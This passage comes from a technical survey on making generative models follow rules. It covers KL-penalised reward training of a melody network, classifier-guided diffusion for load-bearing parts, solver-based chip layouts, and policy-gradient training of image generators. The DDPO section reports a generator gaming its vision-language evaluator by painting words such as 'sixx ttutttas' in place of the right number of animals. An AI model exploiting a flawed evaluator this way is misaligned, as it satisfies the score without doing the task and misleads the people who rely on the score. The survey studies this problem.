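Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 60% to repeating the last note and 5% to moving up one step. The logarithms are −0.5 and −3.0, so the repeat scores higher when neither note breaks a rule. But a fifth repeat in a row brings a penalty of 100 points, which $c$ doubles to 200. The repeat then scores −200.5, far below the step up's −3.0.

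A note also affects what can follow it, so the researchers trained the network by Q-learning. For each possible next event, the network estimates the immediate reward plus the future reward that the event makes possible. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the following step. The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward one step ahead counted half as much and a reward two steps ahead counted a quarter as much.

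### The distribution that a KL penalty aims for

Adding $\log p$ to the reward gives only one of the two terms in a KL penalty. For a generator with distribution $q$, the penalty is the average of $\log q(x)-\log p(x)$ over the generator's own samples. Subtracting it from the reward adds both $\log p(x)$ and $-\log q(x)$. The second term is large for samples the generator seldom makes, so it favours variety. The plain Q-learning version omits the second term, and its ideal generator always plays the event with the highest estimated value. Jaques and colleagues also tested two methods with the full penalty, Ψ-learning and G-learning.

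The full objective has an exact solution. Let $x$ be a complete melody, $r(x)$ its total rule score without discounting, and $\beta$ the coefficient of the KL penalty. The aim is to find the distribution $q$ that maximises:

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The constant $c$ in RL Tuner plays the part of $\beta$, since dividing the reward by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by it. To solve the problem, define a candidate distribution that multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

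$$q^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the candidate:

$$r(x)=\beta\left[\log q^*(x)-\log p(x)+\log Z\right]$$

Putting this into $J(q)$ makes the terms in $\log p(x)$ cancel:

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique optimum. The argument does not depend on what $x$ is, and *DreOPD* (2026) uses the same proof for flow-matching generators.

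Comparing two samples $x$ and $y$ under the optimum gives:

$$\frac{q^*(x)}{q^*(y)}=\frac{p(x)}{p(y)}\,e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

If two melodies have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. If one valid melody was twice as likely as another before training, it is still twice as likely afterwards. The optimal model makes melodies that break the rules less likely and otherwise preserves what the reference model learned from the songs.

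Consider a single rule, with a reward of 1 for obeying it and 0 for breaking it. If the reference model breaks the rule at a rate of $v$, the optimum breaks it at a rate of:

$$v'=\frac{v}{v+(1-v)\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

| β | Factor in favour of valid samples | Violation rate, from 30% | KL divergence, from 30% | Violation rate, from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 13.6% | 0.07 nats | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.5% | 0.19 nats | 93.1% |
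| 0.2 | 148 | 0.3% | 0.34 nats | 40.0% |

If a generator initially breaks the rule in 30% of its samples, training with a weak penalty on divergence almost eliminates the violations and changes little else. A generator that starts at 99% still breaks the rule in 40% of its samples at the same setting, because its valid samples were initially rare. Only the ratio of the reward to the penalty weight $\beta$ matters, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

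As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the distribution that filtering would give, which consists of the reference model's valid samples in their original relative proportions. But when $\beta$ is exactly zero, any mixture of valid samples earns the full reward, so a generator that always produces the same valid melody is also optimal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse can happen even with a perfect reward. If one sequence scores higher than all others, the best generator without a KL penalty produces only that sequence. They interpret $p(x)$ as a prior belief about what samples should look like and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as evidence that updates it.

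The drawback of keeping the old proportions is that if the reference model generates one valid melody 100 times as often as an equally good one, the optimum does too. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when all valid answers earn the same reward and the penalty is weak, the optimum tends to concentrate on a few of them, so a better training algorithm can't fix the problem. They instead rescale the rewards so that the optimum gives substantial probability to all kinds of high-scoring samples, and they report better diversity and performance in language models and models of chemical structures.

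The formula also boosts a sample that wrongly passes the evaluator as much as one that follows the rule, which matters when the evaluator is misspecified.

### Faults before and after training

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies with each version of the network and counted how often they followed the rules.

| Measure | Goal | Original | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessive run of repeats | Lower | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
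| Notes outside the key | Lower | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | Higher | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Leaps resolved | Higher | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies whose highest note occurs once | Higher | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies whose lowest note occurs once | Higher | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Notes in a motif | Higher | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
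| Notes in a repeated motif | Higher | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Every method nearly eliminated excessive repeats, the fault with the heaviest penalty. With $c=0.5$, each 100-point penalty multiplies a melody's probability at the optimum by $e^{-200}$, which effectively bans it.

Two measures got worse with all three methods. One was the share of notes outside the key, which rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with Ψ-learning, 1.0% with Q-learning and 28.7% with G-learning. Jaques and colleagues write that the Q and Ψ models learned to play in key, but the original network already did so more reliably. This may be because a melody that mostly repeats one note has few chances to leave its key.

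The share of melodies whose highest note occurs only once also fell. The researchers attribute this to the small reward, 3 points at the end of a melody. But by the formula for the optimum, 3 points at $c=0.5$ should multiply the odds of a unique highest note by about 400 if no other rule interferes. The discount is probably part of the explanation. Because the reward comes at the end, it counts for only about a thousandth of its value for a note ten steps earlier, so training can hardly link the reward to the note that decided it. The formula gives the optimum for the undiscounted objective, and a training run with a heavy discount can end up far from it.

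The improvements also vary in size. After training, about 71% of the Q and Ψ melodies still began on the wrong note. The original network had little training on openings, because the researchers left the first eight notes of each melody out of its loss. Repeated motifs became up to 16 times as common but still covered only about one note in 900. The share of notes in ordinary motifs rose much more, from 5.9% to about 75%, but any three different notes in a bar count as a motif, whether or not a listener would hear a musical idea in them.

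Melodies generated with G-learning almost never exceeded the limit of four repeats, yet Jaques and colleagues heard sequences of repeated notes in them, possibly because the rule does not penalise shorter runs. The melodies' average correlation with themselves one beat later was 0.55, far above the threshold of 0.15, whereas the original network's was −0.16. The researchers suggest that the repeats came from the reference model, which strongly favours repetition. G-learning multiplies that model's probabilities directly into the choice of each note.

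### Listeners, and training on the rules alone

To test whether the melodies that followed the rules more closely were also better, the team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two melodies they preferred, and collected 192 ratings. Listeners rated the melodies from all three retrained networks significantly higher than those of the original ($p<0.001$). They also preferred Q and Ψ to G, with no significant difference between Q and Ψ.

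The result shows that listeners found the retrained networks' melodies more pleasant than those of a network that mostly repeated the same note, which is a weak baseline. Listeners did not compare the melodies with human compositions. They also didn't hear melodies from a fourth network, which the researchers had trained from the original weights on the rules alone, with no reward for staying close to the reference model.

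The researchers tracked the rules-only network's score on the music rules and how likely its notes were under the reference model. The average log-probability of its notes fell to −3.65, equivalent to a probability of 2.6% per event, or one in 38. All three RL Tuner versions kept higher averages. Jaques and colleagues describe the rules-only network as essentially random by the standards of the reference model, since there are 38 possible events. That slightly overstates the loss, because the reference model assigns most events very low probabilities, so truly random notes would have an even lower average log-probability. The network had still lost much of what the original learned from real songs, even though it started from the original's weights.

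The comparison shows that the frozen copy preserved information about the training data. It doesn't show how much that information contributed to the pleasantness of the music, because listeners never judged the rules-only melodies. The researchers' choice of settings provides indirect evidence. They could have raised the rule scores further by changing the rewards, but they kept the values that sounded best to them, so at least to their ears, higher scores no longer meant better music.

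Jaques and colleagues kept the data model throughout because they did not fully trust hand-made rewards. In fields such as music and language, they argue, the true reward is unavailable or imperfect. Some earlier methods trained on data only to give the network a good start, then optimised the reward. In RL Tuner, the generator is meant to learn mostly from data, with the reward correcting particular faults. This works only as far as the data model is right. The model protects against strange melodies that exploit the rules, but it also favours the repeated notes that the rules were meant to remove.

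### What later work kept

The exponential formula is older than RL Tuner. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces its use in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely on their own. RL Tuner was based directly on the control-theory work and applied it to a network already trained on data.

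Later systems kept the frozen reference model and the adjustable penalty, but mostly replaced Q-learning with policy gradients, including for diffusion models. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that the KL penalty was still ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for large language models. Its effect depends on where developers put it. RL Tuner adds the reference model's log-probability to the reward, while some popular recent methods add an estimate of the KL divergence to the training loss. The gradient of the usual estimate differs on average from the true gradient of the penalty.

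Shah and colleagues compared the options by training language models on mathematics problems. For one model with 7 billion weights, putting the log-probability ratio in the reward gave relative improvements averaging 6% on mathematics and 19% on questions from other sciences over putting the usual estimate in the loss. Training collapsed when they put the usual estimate in the reward. In both stable versions, a smaller penalty gave better results on the mathematics test. The reward in these experiments compared each answer with a known solution, which is a much more reliable score than a list of rules for pleasant melodies.

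Even at the optimum, a model trained with a finite reward has some probability of producing every kind of violation that the reference model could. *Melodic Line Generation with RNNs, RL and CP*, a 2022 conference talk, addressed this by combining RL Tuner with constraint programming, a family of search methods whose solutions satisfy every stated constraint. The talk's abstract describes the two as complementary because learned models imitate a dataset but can't enforce constraints, while constraint programs enforce them but don't necessarily produce music that sounds like the dataset.

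## Load-bearing parts and chip layouts without illegal shapes

Reward training of the kind Jaques and colleagues used changes the generator's weights and leaves some violations even at its optimum. Researchers have tried to enforce rules on two kinds of black-and-white image without changing the weights. For load-bearing parts, a classifier steers each sampling step. For chip layouts, the generator only arranges the shapes, and a solver then calculates every width and gap.

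### One stray pixel

Topology optimization searches for the best way to distribute a limited amount of material in a fixed space, given where the part is held and where loads act on it. The usual aim is to minimize compliance, which measures how much the part gives under its load. The standard method, SIMP, simulates the forces in a trial design, adjusts the material and repeats. This is slow, so researchers train generators on its finished designs. Mazé and Ahmed (2022) did so in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* with a diffusion model called TopoDiff. Its designs are images of 64 by 64 pixels, and each pixel is either solid or empty.

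Such an image has 4,096 pixels. A single solid pixel that touches no other changes only 0.02% of it but makes the part invalid, because nobody can manufacture a part with a piece of metal attached to nothing. A loss that adds up pixel errors barely increases for this mistake. Mazé and Ahmed point out that it also misses a more dangerous one. If a few pixels are missing at a critical place, the part may lose most of its stiffness.

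A connected-component check finds floating material exactly. The program starts at any solid pixel, marks every solid pixel it can reach by moving from neighbour to neighbour, and then looks for unmarked solid pixels. If any remain, the part is in more than one piece. The designers only have to decide whether pixels that meet at a corner count as neighbours.

The sampler can't use this result for guidance, though, because the check returns only pass or fail. Making one pixel slightly darker almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A half-denoised image also consists of grey values, which the program would have to round to solid or empty before checking. In heavy noise, almost every rounded image would fail.

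A trained classifier avoids this problem because its output is a probability that changes smoothly with each pixel. Mazé and Ahmed built a set of 70,000 designs, added floating fragments to half of them, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. The classifier gives the sampler a gradient, but it only approximates a rule that a short program could check without error.

### How a classifier steers the sampler

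Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, worked out the usual form of classifier guidance. At each step, a diffusion model takes a noisy image $x_{t+1}$ and predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, from which the sampler draws the slightly cleaner image $x_t$. Guidance multiplies this Gaussian by the classifier's probability that $x_t$ has a desired property $y$, such as being in one piece:

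$$p(x_t\mid x_{t+1},y)\;\propto\;p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\;p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$$

Sampling from the product directly is impractical. But a single step changes the image very little, and over so short a distance the logarithm of the classifier's probability is close to a straight line. Let $g$ be its gradient at $\mu$. Adding this line to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives:

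$$-\tfrac12(x_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\mu)+(x_t-\mu)^\top g=-\tfrac12(x_t-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\mu-\Sigma g)+\text{constant}$$

The right-hand side describes the same Gaussian with its mean moved by $\Sigma g$. A guided step therefore runs as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the current image.
2. The classifier scores $\mu$, and the program computes $g$, which has one value for every pixel.
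3. The sampler moves the mean to $\mu+s\,\Sigma g$, where $s$ is an adjustable strength.
4. It draws the next image from the Gaussian around the new mean.

Suppose the model predicts a value of 0.40 for a stray pixel (0 is empty, 1 is solid) with a variance of 0.01, and the classifier's log-probability falls by 10 per unit increase in the pixel's value. With $s=1$, the mean moves by −0.1, to 0.30. Over many steps, these shifts can erase a stray fragment or connect it to the rest of the shape.

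Guided sampling targets the same distribution as KL-penalised reward training, but only approximates it. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) describes this target as $p(x)\,r(x)^s$, where $p$ is the generator's distribution and $r(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ is acceptable. This is the optimum of KL-penalised training when the reward is $\log r(x)$ and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is $1/s$.

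Raising $s$ is like weakening the penalty, and it also makes the samples less varied. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Dhariwal and Nichol found that with $s=1$ the classifier gave the intended label about 50% probability, but the pictures didn't match the label to a human eye. With $s=10$ the probability was close to 100% and the pictures looked right. For a generator trained without labels, precision (roughly, the share of samples that look realistic) rose from 0.61 without guidance to 0.76, while recall (the share of the real images' variety that the samples cover) fell from 0.63 to 0.44. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still lists the loss of diversity as the method's main drawback.

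The classifier has to work on $x_t$ while it is still noisy, so its training images need the same kinds and amounts of noise. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, note that this rules out most ready-made classifiers. They also warn that following a classifier's gradient is how one builds an adversarial attack, a set of small changes that fools the classifier. Yoon and colleagues saw poor results when they guided noisy images with a classifier trained on clean ones. They instead gave the classifier the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image and traced the gradient back through the diffusion model. This worked well in their experiments, but nothing guarantees that it samples from the right distribution.

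TopoDiff's classifier was trained on noisy images, but it still became less accurate as noise hid more of the image. It was right 98.8% of the time at noise levels of up to 25%, 76.8% between 25% and 75%, and 54.6% above that, compared with 50% for guessing. Mazé and Ahmed therefore used the classifier only below a set noise level. They also trained a network to predict compliance and used it as a second guide. The sampler applies the correction for stiffness first, then computes the correction for floating material at the corrected point, so that the second takes account of the first.

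### How much guidance added

Mazé and Ahmed trained TopoDiff on 30,000 SIMP designs. The generator receives the required amount of material, the loads, and maps of the stresses that the loads would cause in a solid block. They tested it on 1,800 new tasks with support arrangements from the training data and 1,000 tasks with five arrangements that were not in that data, running each test nine times. They compared it with TopologyGAN, an earlier generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its designs from real ones.

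| Generator | Floating material: familiar supports | Floating material: new supports | Mean compliance error: familiar | Mean compliance error: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopologyGAN | 46.8% | 67.9% | 48.5% | 143.1% |
| TopoDiff, unguided | 6.6% | 7.5% | 4.1% | 22.1% |
| TopoDiff, guided | 5.5% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 18.4% |

The compliance error compares each design with the SIMP design for the same task. On the new supports, guided TopoDiff produced about one-eleventh as many designs with floating material as TopologyGAN, but guidance accounted for very little of that reduction. On familiar supports, the violation rate fell by 41 percentage points, 40 of them from switching to an unguided diffusion model. Guidance removed about a sixth of the remaining violations, or roughly 20 designs in 1,800. It did not significantly change stiffness on familiar supports but improved it somewhat on new ones,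 mainly by preventing very weak designs.

The classifier is 98.8% accurate but helps less than that figure might suggest. One likely reason is that it becomes reliable too late in sampling, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. Another is that the researchers made its faulty training examples by adding fragments to designs, and a generator's own mistakes may look different.

At these rates, the exact check would have been more useful as a filter. If the sampler discards each unguided design that fails and draws another, it needs 1.07 draws per design on average, and none of the designs it keeps has floating material. TopoDiff took about 22 seconds per design, so the extra draws would add less than two seconds on average. Failures may cluster on difficult tasks, which would then need many more attempts, but the average added time would still be small. Guidance makes more sense when valid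 samples are rare or when no program can check the finished design.

Better training of the generator can also achieve more than a weak guide. In *On the Noise Scheduling for Generating Plausible Designs with Diffusion Models*, Fan, Vuaille and colleagues (2023) raised the share of plausible bicycle drawings from 83.4% to 93.5% without an evaluator in training or sampling. A person judged 1,000 drawings per model, counting a drawing as implausible if, for example, it lacked a wheel or had an extra handle. The researchers added noise to real drawings, measured at which levels the bicycle disappeared into the background, and concentrated both training and sampling on that middle range. The original model's training and sampling focused more on low noise levels, which determine fine detail. Its pictures had excellent visual quality, but it produced the highest share of implausible bicycles among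 the diffusion models they compared.

### Guides trained on human labels

The connected-component check covers one fault. *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) describes other faults in TopoDiff's designs that people spot at once, such as a beam that stops short of the support it should rest on. Kim, Park and Kim collected human labels and trained guides on them, following a method from Yoon and colleagues that needs very few labels.

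In one of the original experiments, Yoon and colleagues tried to stop a generator of handwritten digits from drawing sevens with a crossbar, which made up 11.9% of its output. About 100 labels, including 10 crossed sevens, took less than two minutes to collect and reduced the share to 0.42%. In another experiment, 30 examples of watermarked church photographs and three minutes of labelling reduced the share of watermarked images from 11.4% to 0.76%. The researchers trained five small classifiers, each on all the bad examples and a different random selection of good ones, and multiplied their outputs. If four of them rate an image at 0.9 and the fifth at 0.1, the product is only 0.07, so one low rating is enough to steer the sampler away from the image. Using five classifiers instead of one cut the share of watermarked images from 3.0% to 1.4%, and further refinements of the guidance brought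 it down to 0.76%.

Kim and colleagues asked people to mark TopoDiff's designs for two faults, a violated support condition and floating material. Floating material included weakly attached pieces, so this category was broader than the connectivity rule. People typically labelled more than 20 designs in a session of under two minutes, and the whole set often had fewer than 100. For each fault, Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on noisy versions of the labelled designs. They used the support classifier alongside TopoDiff's compliance network throughout sampling, but used the floating-material classifier only in the late steps. They then had people label a batch of guided designs, trained a second pair of classifiers, and averaged the predictions from both rounds.

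To test the result, they drew three designs for each of 100 random tasks with each version, and a person judged all 900.

| Version | Support faults | Floating material |
|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | 31.3% | 7.3% |
| After two rounds | 28.7% | 4.7% |

Plain TopoDiff had support faults in 48.3% of its designs, so the first round of labels made a real difference. The second round reduced the number of designs with support faults by only 8 in 300, which could be chance. Floating material became slightly more common after the first round, then dropped from 22 designs to 14 after the second, which could also be chance. More than a quarter of the designs still had a support fault after the second round.

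The 48.3% is perhaps the most informative number. TopoDiff did well on Mazé and Ahmed's measures, which covered stiffness, the amount of material, floating material and whether there was material at each load. None of these directly tested whether the part was properly attached to its supports. Part of that rule would be easy to program, since a connected-component check can detect whether the main piece reaches a support at all. Very thin or partial attachments are harder to define, so a classifier trained on a few dozen human judgements may be the quickest evaluator to build for them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier is only as good as its labels, and that guides for different faults can conflict.

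### Chip layouts with the distances left open

A chip's wiring consists of layers of metal shapes that must follow the design rules of the manufacturing process. The simplest set specifies a minimum width for each wire, a minimum distance between neighbouring wires, and a range for the area of each shape. Engineers need large, varied libraries of small legal layouts for tasks such as testing the software that predicts printing errors.

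*DiffPattern* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) avoids teaching a network these lengths. It uses an existing representation in which a line runs along every edge of every shape and continues across the whole layout, forming an irregular grid. A matrix of zeros and ones, called the topology, records which cells contain metal, and two lists record the distances between neighbouring lines. For example, two vertical wires have the topology 0 1 0 1 0 (space, wire, space, wire, space) and five horizontal distances.

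The generator produces only the matrix. It is a diffusion model for binary values, so it flips cells at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. The probability of a flip rises from 1% at the first step to 50% at the last. After 1,000 steps each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network learns to reverse the process. A simple program then discards topologies that would be illegal whatever the distances, such as those in which two shapes meet only at a corner. Fewer than one in a thousand fail this test.

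For each remaining topology, a solver looks for distances $\delta$ that satisfy all the rules at once:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\delta_i>0,\qquad \textstyle\sum_i \delta_i=L\\
&\textstyle\sum_{i=a}^{b}\delta_i\ge w_{\min}\ \text{ for every wire width from line } a \text{ to line } b\\
&\textstyle\sum_{i=a}^{b}\delta_i\ge s_{\min}\ \text{ for every gap}\\
&A_{\min}\le\textstyle\sum\delta^{x}_i\,\delta^{y}_j\le A_{\max}\ \text{ for every shape}
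\end{aligned}
$$

Here $L$ is the side length of the layout, and $\delta^x$ and $\delta^y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances. If $L$ is 100 units, the minimum width 20 and the minimum gap 25, then the distances for the two wires could be 15, 20, 30, 20 and 15. Five wires side by side would need at least 200 units, so no solution would exist and the program would have to drop that topology. The width and gap rules involve only sums, but the area rule multiplies horizontal by vertical distances, so the problem needs a nonlinear solver. Wang, Shen and colleagues call the procedure a white box because anyone can read the rules it enforces.

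They generated 100,000 layouts and checked them with KLayout, a separate program. The rival systems in the table came from earlier work. One is an autoencoder, a network that compresses layouts into codes and produces new layouts from altered codes. A second network, LegalGAN, is meant to repair the autoencoder's output. LayouTransformer writes a layout as a sequence of corners and edges. *DiffPattern-Flex* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later added a method that uses no neural network and instead cuts real layouts into quarters and recombines them.

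| Method | Legal layouts out of 100,000 | Diversity of the legal layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (VCAE) | 2,126 | 9.98 |
| Recombined quarters | 24,474 | 10.07 |
| VCAE with LegalGAN | 84,510 | 9.87 |
| LayouTransformer | 89,726 | 10.53 |
| DiffPattern | 100,000 | 10.82 |
| DiffPattern-Flex | 100,000 | 11.71 |

Every layout is legal because the solver returns only layouts that follow the rules. The experiment also showed that the solver found an answer every time, in more than 100 million attempts. It would have failed if the generator had produced unrealistically crowded topologies.

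Diversity here is the entropy, in bits, of the number of grid lines in each direction. The real layouts score 10.78. DiffPattern-Flex scores 11.71, equivalent to about 3,400 equally common combinations of line counts, compared with 1,800 for DiffPattern. The measure ignores how the shapes are arranged and how large they are, so the score stayed exactly the same when Wang, Shen and colleagues calculated 100 different sets of distances for every topology, producing ten million legal layouts.

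DiffPattern-Flex's gain comes from more varied training data. Its designers flipped, rotated, mirrored and spliced real topologies, and kept only the results that the solver could make legal. They also sped up both the generator and the solver. The generator now takes ten denoising steps at a time, which cuts the time per topology from 0.54 to 0.07 seconds with almost no loss of diversity. The solver first solves four smaller blocks, then uses their solutions as the starting point for the whole layout, which cuts its average time from 0.27 to 0.11 seconds.

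### Choosing between a solver and a reward

A solver is the better choice if the rule can be written as constraints on quantities that the generator leaves open and solutions are quick to find. The violation rate is then zero, and the generator has no score to exploit. Rules are also easy to change. Wang, Shen and colleagues increased the minimum gap and obtained legal layouts from the same topologies without retraining, whereas a generator trained on a reward for the old gap would have to learn the new one. Misspecification is still a problem, because a solver also enforces any constraints that its designers got wrong.

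Leaving the distances open isn't always enough for load-bearing parts. Suppose a topology contains a solid cell surrounded by empty ones. The solver can stretch or shrink the gap around it, but every distance has to stay above zero, so no choice of distances will connect the cell to the rest. Connectedness is a property of the topology, which DiffPattern leaves to its network. A solver that enforced connectedness would have to change the cells themselves without weakening the part.

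Real design rules cause a different difficulty, because the solver must combine discrete choices with continuous distances. Zhou, Korrapati and colleagues (2024), in *PatternPaint*, used the full rules for Intel's 18A process, which allow only certain wire widths and make the permitted gap depend on the widths of the neighbouring wires. With three allowed widths, a layout of 30 wires has about 200 trillion combinations of widths. Good algorithms rule out most of them without trying each one, but the running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the layout. Under these rules, the earlier learning-based methods produced no legal layouts, even with 1,000 training examples. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also say that their solver may find no legal solution in the time available when the rules are very strict and complex.

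Zhou and colleagues went back to generating pixels and checking the result. Their diffusion model erases part of a legal layout and fills it in to match the surroundings, which already obey the rules. A checker then discards the failures. Starting from 20 legal examples, they obtained more than 4,000 new ones. This is enough for a test library, where the number of discarded candidates doesn't matter, but it would be less satisfactory for an engineer who needs one particular layout to be legal.

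Solvers can sometimes handle complicated rules. *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration* (2026) describes a system that encodes all the conditional rules of its target process as constraints and fully enforces them. Each problem stays small because the system lays out standard cells, the small building blocks of a chip. *CleanRoute* (2026) describes a program for wiring analog circuits that checks some rules with every move as it lays a wire, and others only once the layout is complete. It accepts a later repair only if the repair causes no new violation of the affected rules. Violations for which it finds no acceptable repair stay in the final report.

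If a rule has an exact checker but no practical solver, the options are to filter samples, guide the sampler, repair the output, or train the generator with the checker's score as a reward. Filtering is usually the best choice when most samples pass, but reward training becomes more attractive when few pass and developers need many valid samples. Even after reward training, a chip designer would still have to run the checker on every layout.

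Repair has recently become more practical. For processes below 2 nanometres, commercial checkers detect breaches of hundreds of conditional rules, but engineers still have to fix them. In *SCALE*, Ho, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 100 violations from a real design, access to the checker and up to half an hour per case. A repair counted only if it removed the violation, caused no new one nearby and left the circuit's connections intact. Claude Code solved 63 cases and Codex solved 85. When a vision-language model trained on rule violations first diagnosed each fault, they solved 88 and 97. The three cases Codex still failed to solve all involved the spacing between shapes that the factory prints with separate masks, and fixing them would have required rerouting wires outside the region the agents could edit.

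## Object counts and written words in generated pictures

A chip checker works from exact coordinates. A rule that a picture must show four dogs, or a shop sign with a particular word on it, is just as easy to state, but a program can apply it only after a perception model has found the dogs or read the sign. Since 2023, researchers have trained text-to-image models on rewards of this kind, mostly with policy gradients. Scores have risen a lot, but how much the pictures have improved depends on the perception model and on what keeps the generator close to the original model during training.

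### Denoising as a series of decisions

A policy gradient raises the probability of good samples and lowers the probability of bad ones, so it needs the probability of each sample. A melody network supplies one probability per note, but calculating the probability of a finished picture under a diffusion model takes far too much computation. Black and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats every denoising step as a separate decision. At each step, the model receives the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy picture $x_t$, and its decision is the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. The reward $r$ arrives only after the last step.

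The probability of a single decision is easy to compute, because the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and whose variance $\sigma_t^2$ is fixed:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

The gradient of the expected reward is then a sum over the steps:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right]$$

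Suppose the network predicts 0.40 for one value in the picture, and the random draw comes out at 0.48. The update moves the prediction towards 0.48 if the finished picture's reward is above average, and away from 0.48 if it is below average. One picture isn't enough to tell which of its thousands of draws helped, so the updates have to be averaged over many pictures. The reward enters the formula as a plain number, so any program that outputs a number can be the evaluator.

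Black and colleagues generated 256 pictures per round and made four updates from them. After the first update, the pictures come from a slightly outdated generator. The ratio $\rho_t$ of the new probability of a decision to the old one corrects for this, but the correction becomes unreliable when the two generators differ much. They therefore clipped it, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method:

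$$J_{\text{clip}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\right]$$

The advantage $A$ is the reward minus the recent average for the same prompt, divided by the recent standard deviation. When $A$ is positive, raising $\rho_t$ above $1+\varepsilon$ brings no further gain, and when $A$ is negative, lowering it below $1-\varepsilon$ brings no further gain. Black and colleagues needed a very small $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001. This clipping keeps each round's change small, but each round starts from the generator the last one produced, so the changes can still add up to a large drift. DDPO had no KL penalty to limit that drift.

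DDPO worked well on rewards that couldn't be put in a prompt, such as the picture's compressed file size. It reached higher rewards than the weighted denoising loss for the same number of scored pictures. For the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the aesthetic score given by a neural network from 5.95 to 6.63. Guidance, which used the same network to steer the model without DDPO training, reached only 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture instead of four seconds.

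### Turtles with a caption

To reward a picture's content, Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model (a network that takes pictures and text and answers in text). LLaVA described each picture, and a second program scored how fully the description covered the prompt. They trained the generator on prompts describing one of 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. After training, the pictures matched the prompts much better, even for "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never drawn correctly. Training on that prompt alone would probably never have worked, because no picture would have earned a higher reward than the others for getting it right. The dolphin pictures improved because the generator was also learning from easier prompts.

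Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing housework may mostly appear as drawings in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator was already adapting to what the evaluator recognised most easily.

When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for drawing the right number of animals, it learned to paint words that loosely resembled the requested number instead of drawing that many. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA's descriptions reflected the written number rather than the number of animals, a weakness that researchers call a typographic attack. The rule and the code that compared the description with the prompt were correct, but the perception model was at fault, and Black and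 colleagues had no general way to prevent its exploitation. For their examples, they looked through the saved versions of each generator and picked the last one before it began to deteriorate, which works only if somebody is looking at the pictures.

### Grading pictures against each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from training language models on mathematics, simplifies the advantage. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Ma and colleagues explain that GRPO needs no such network, because it generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

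$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

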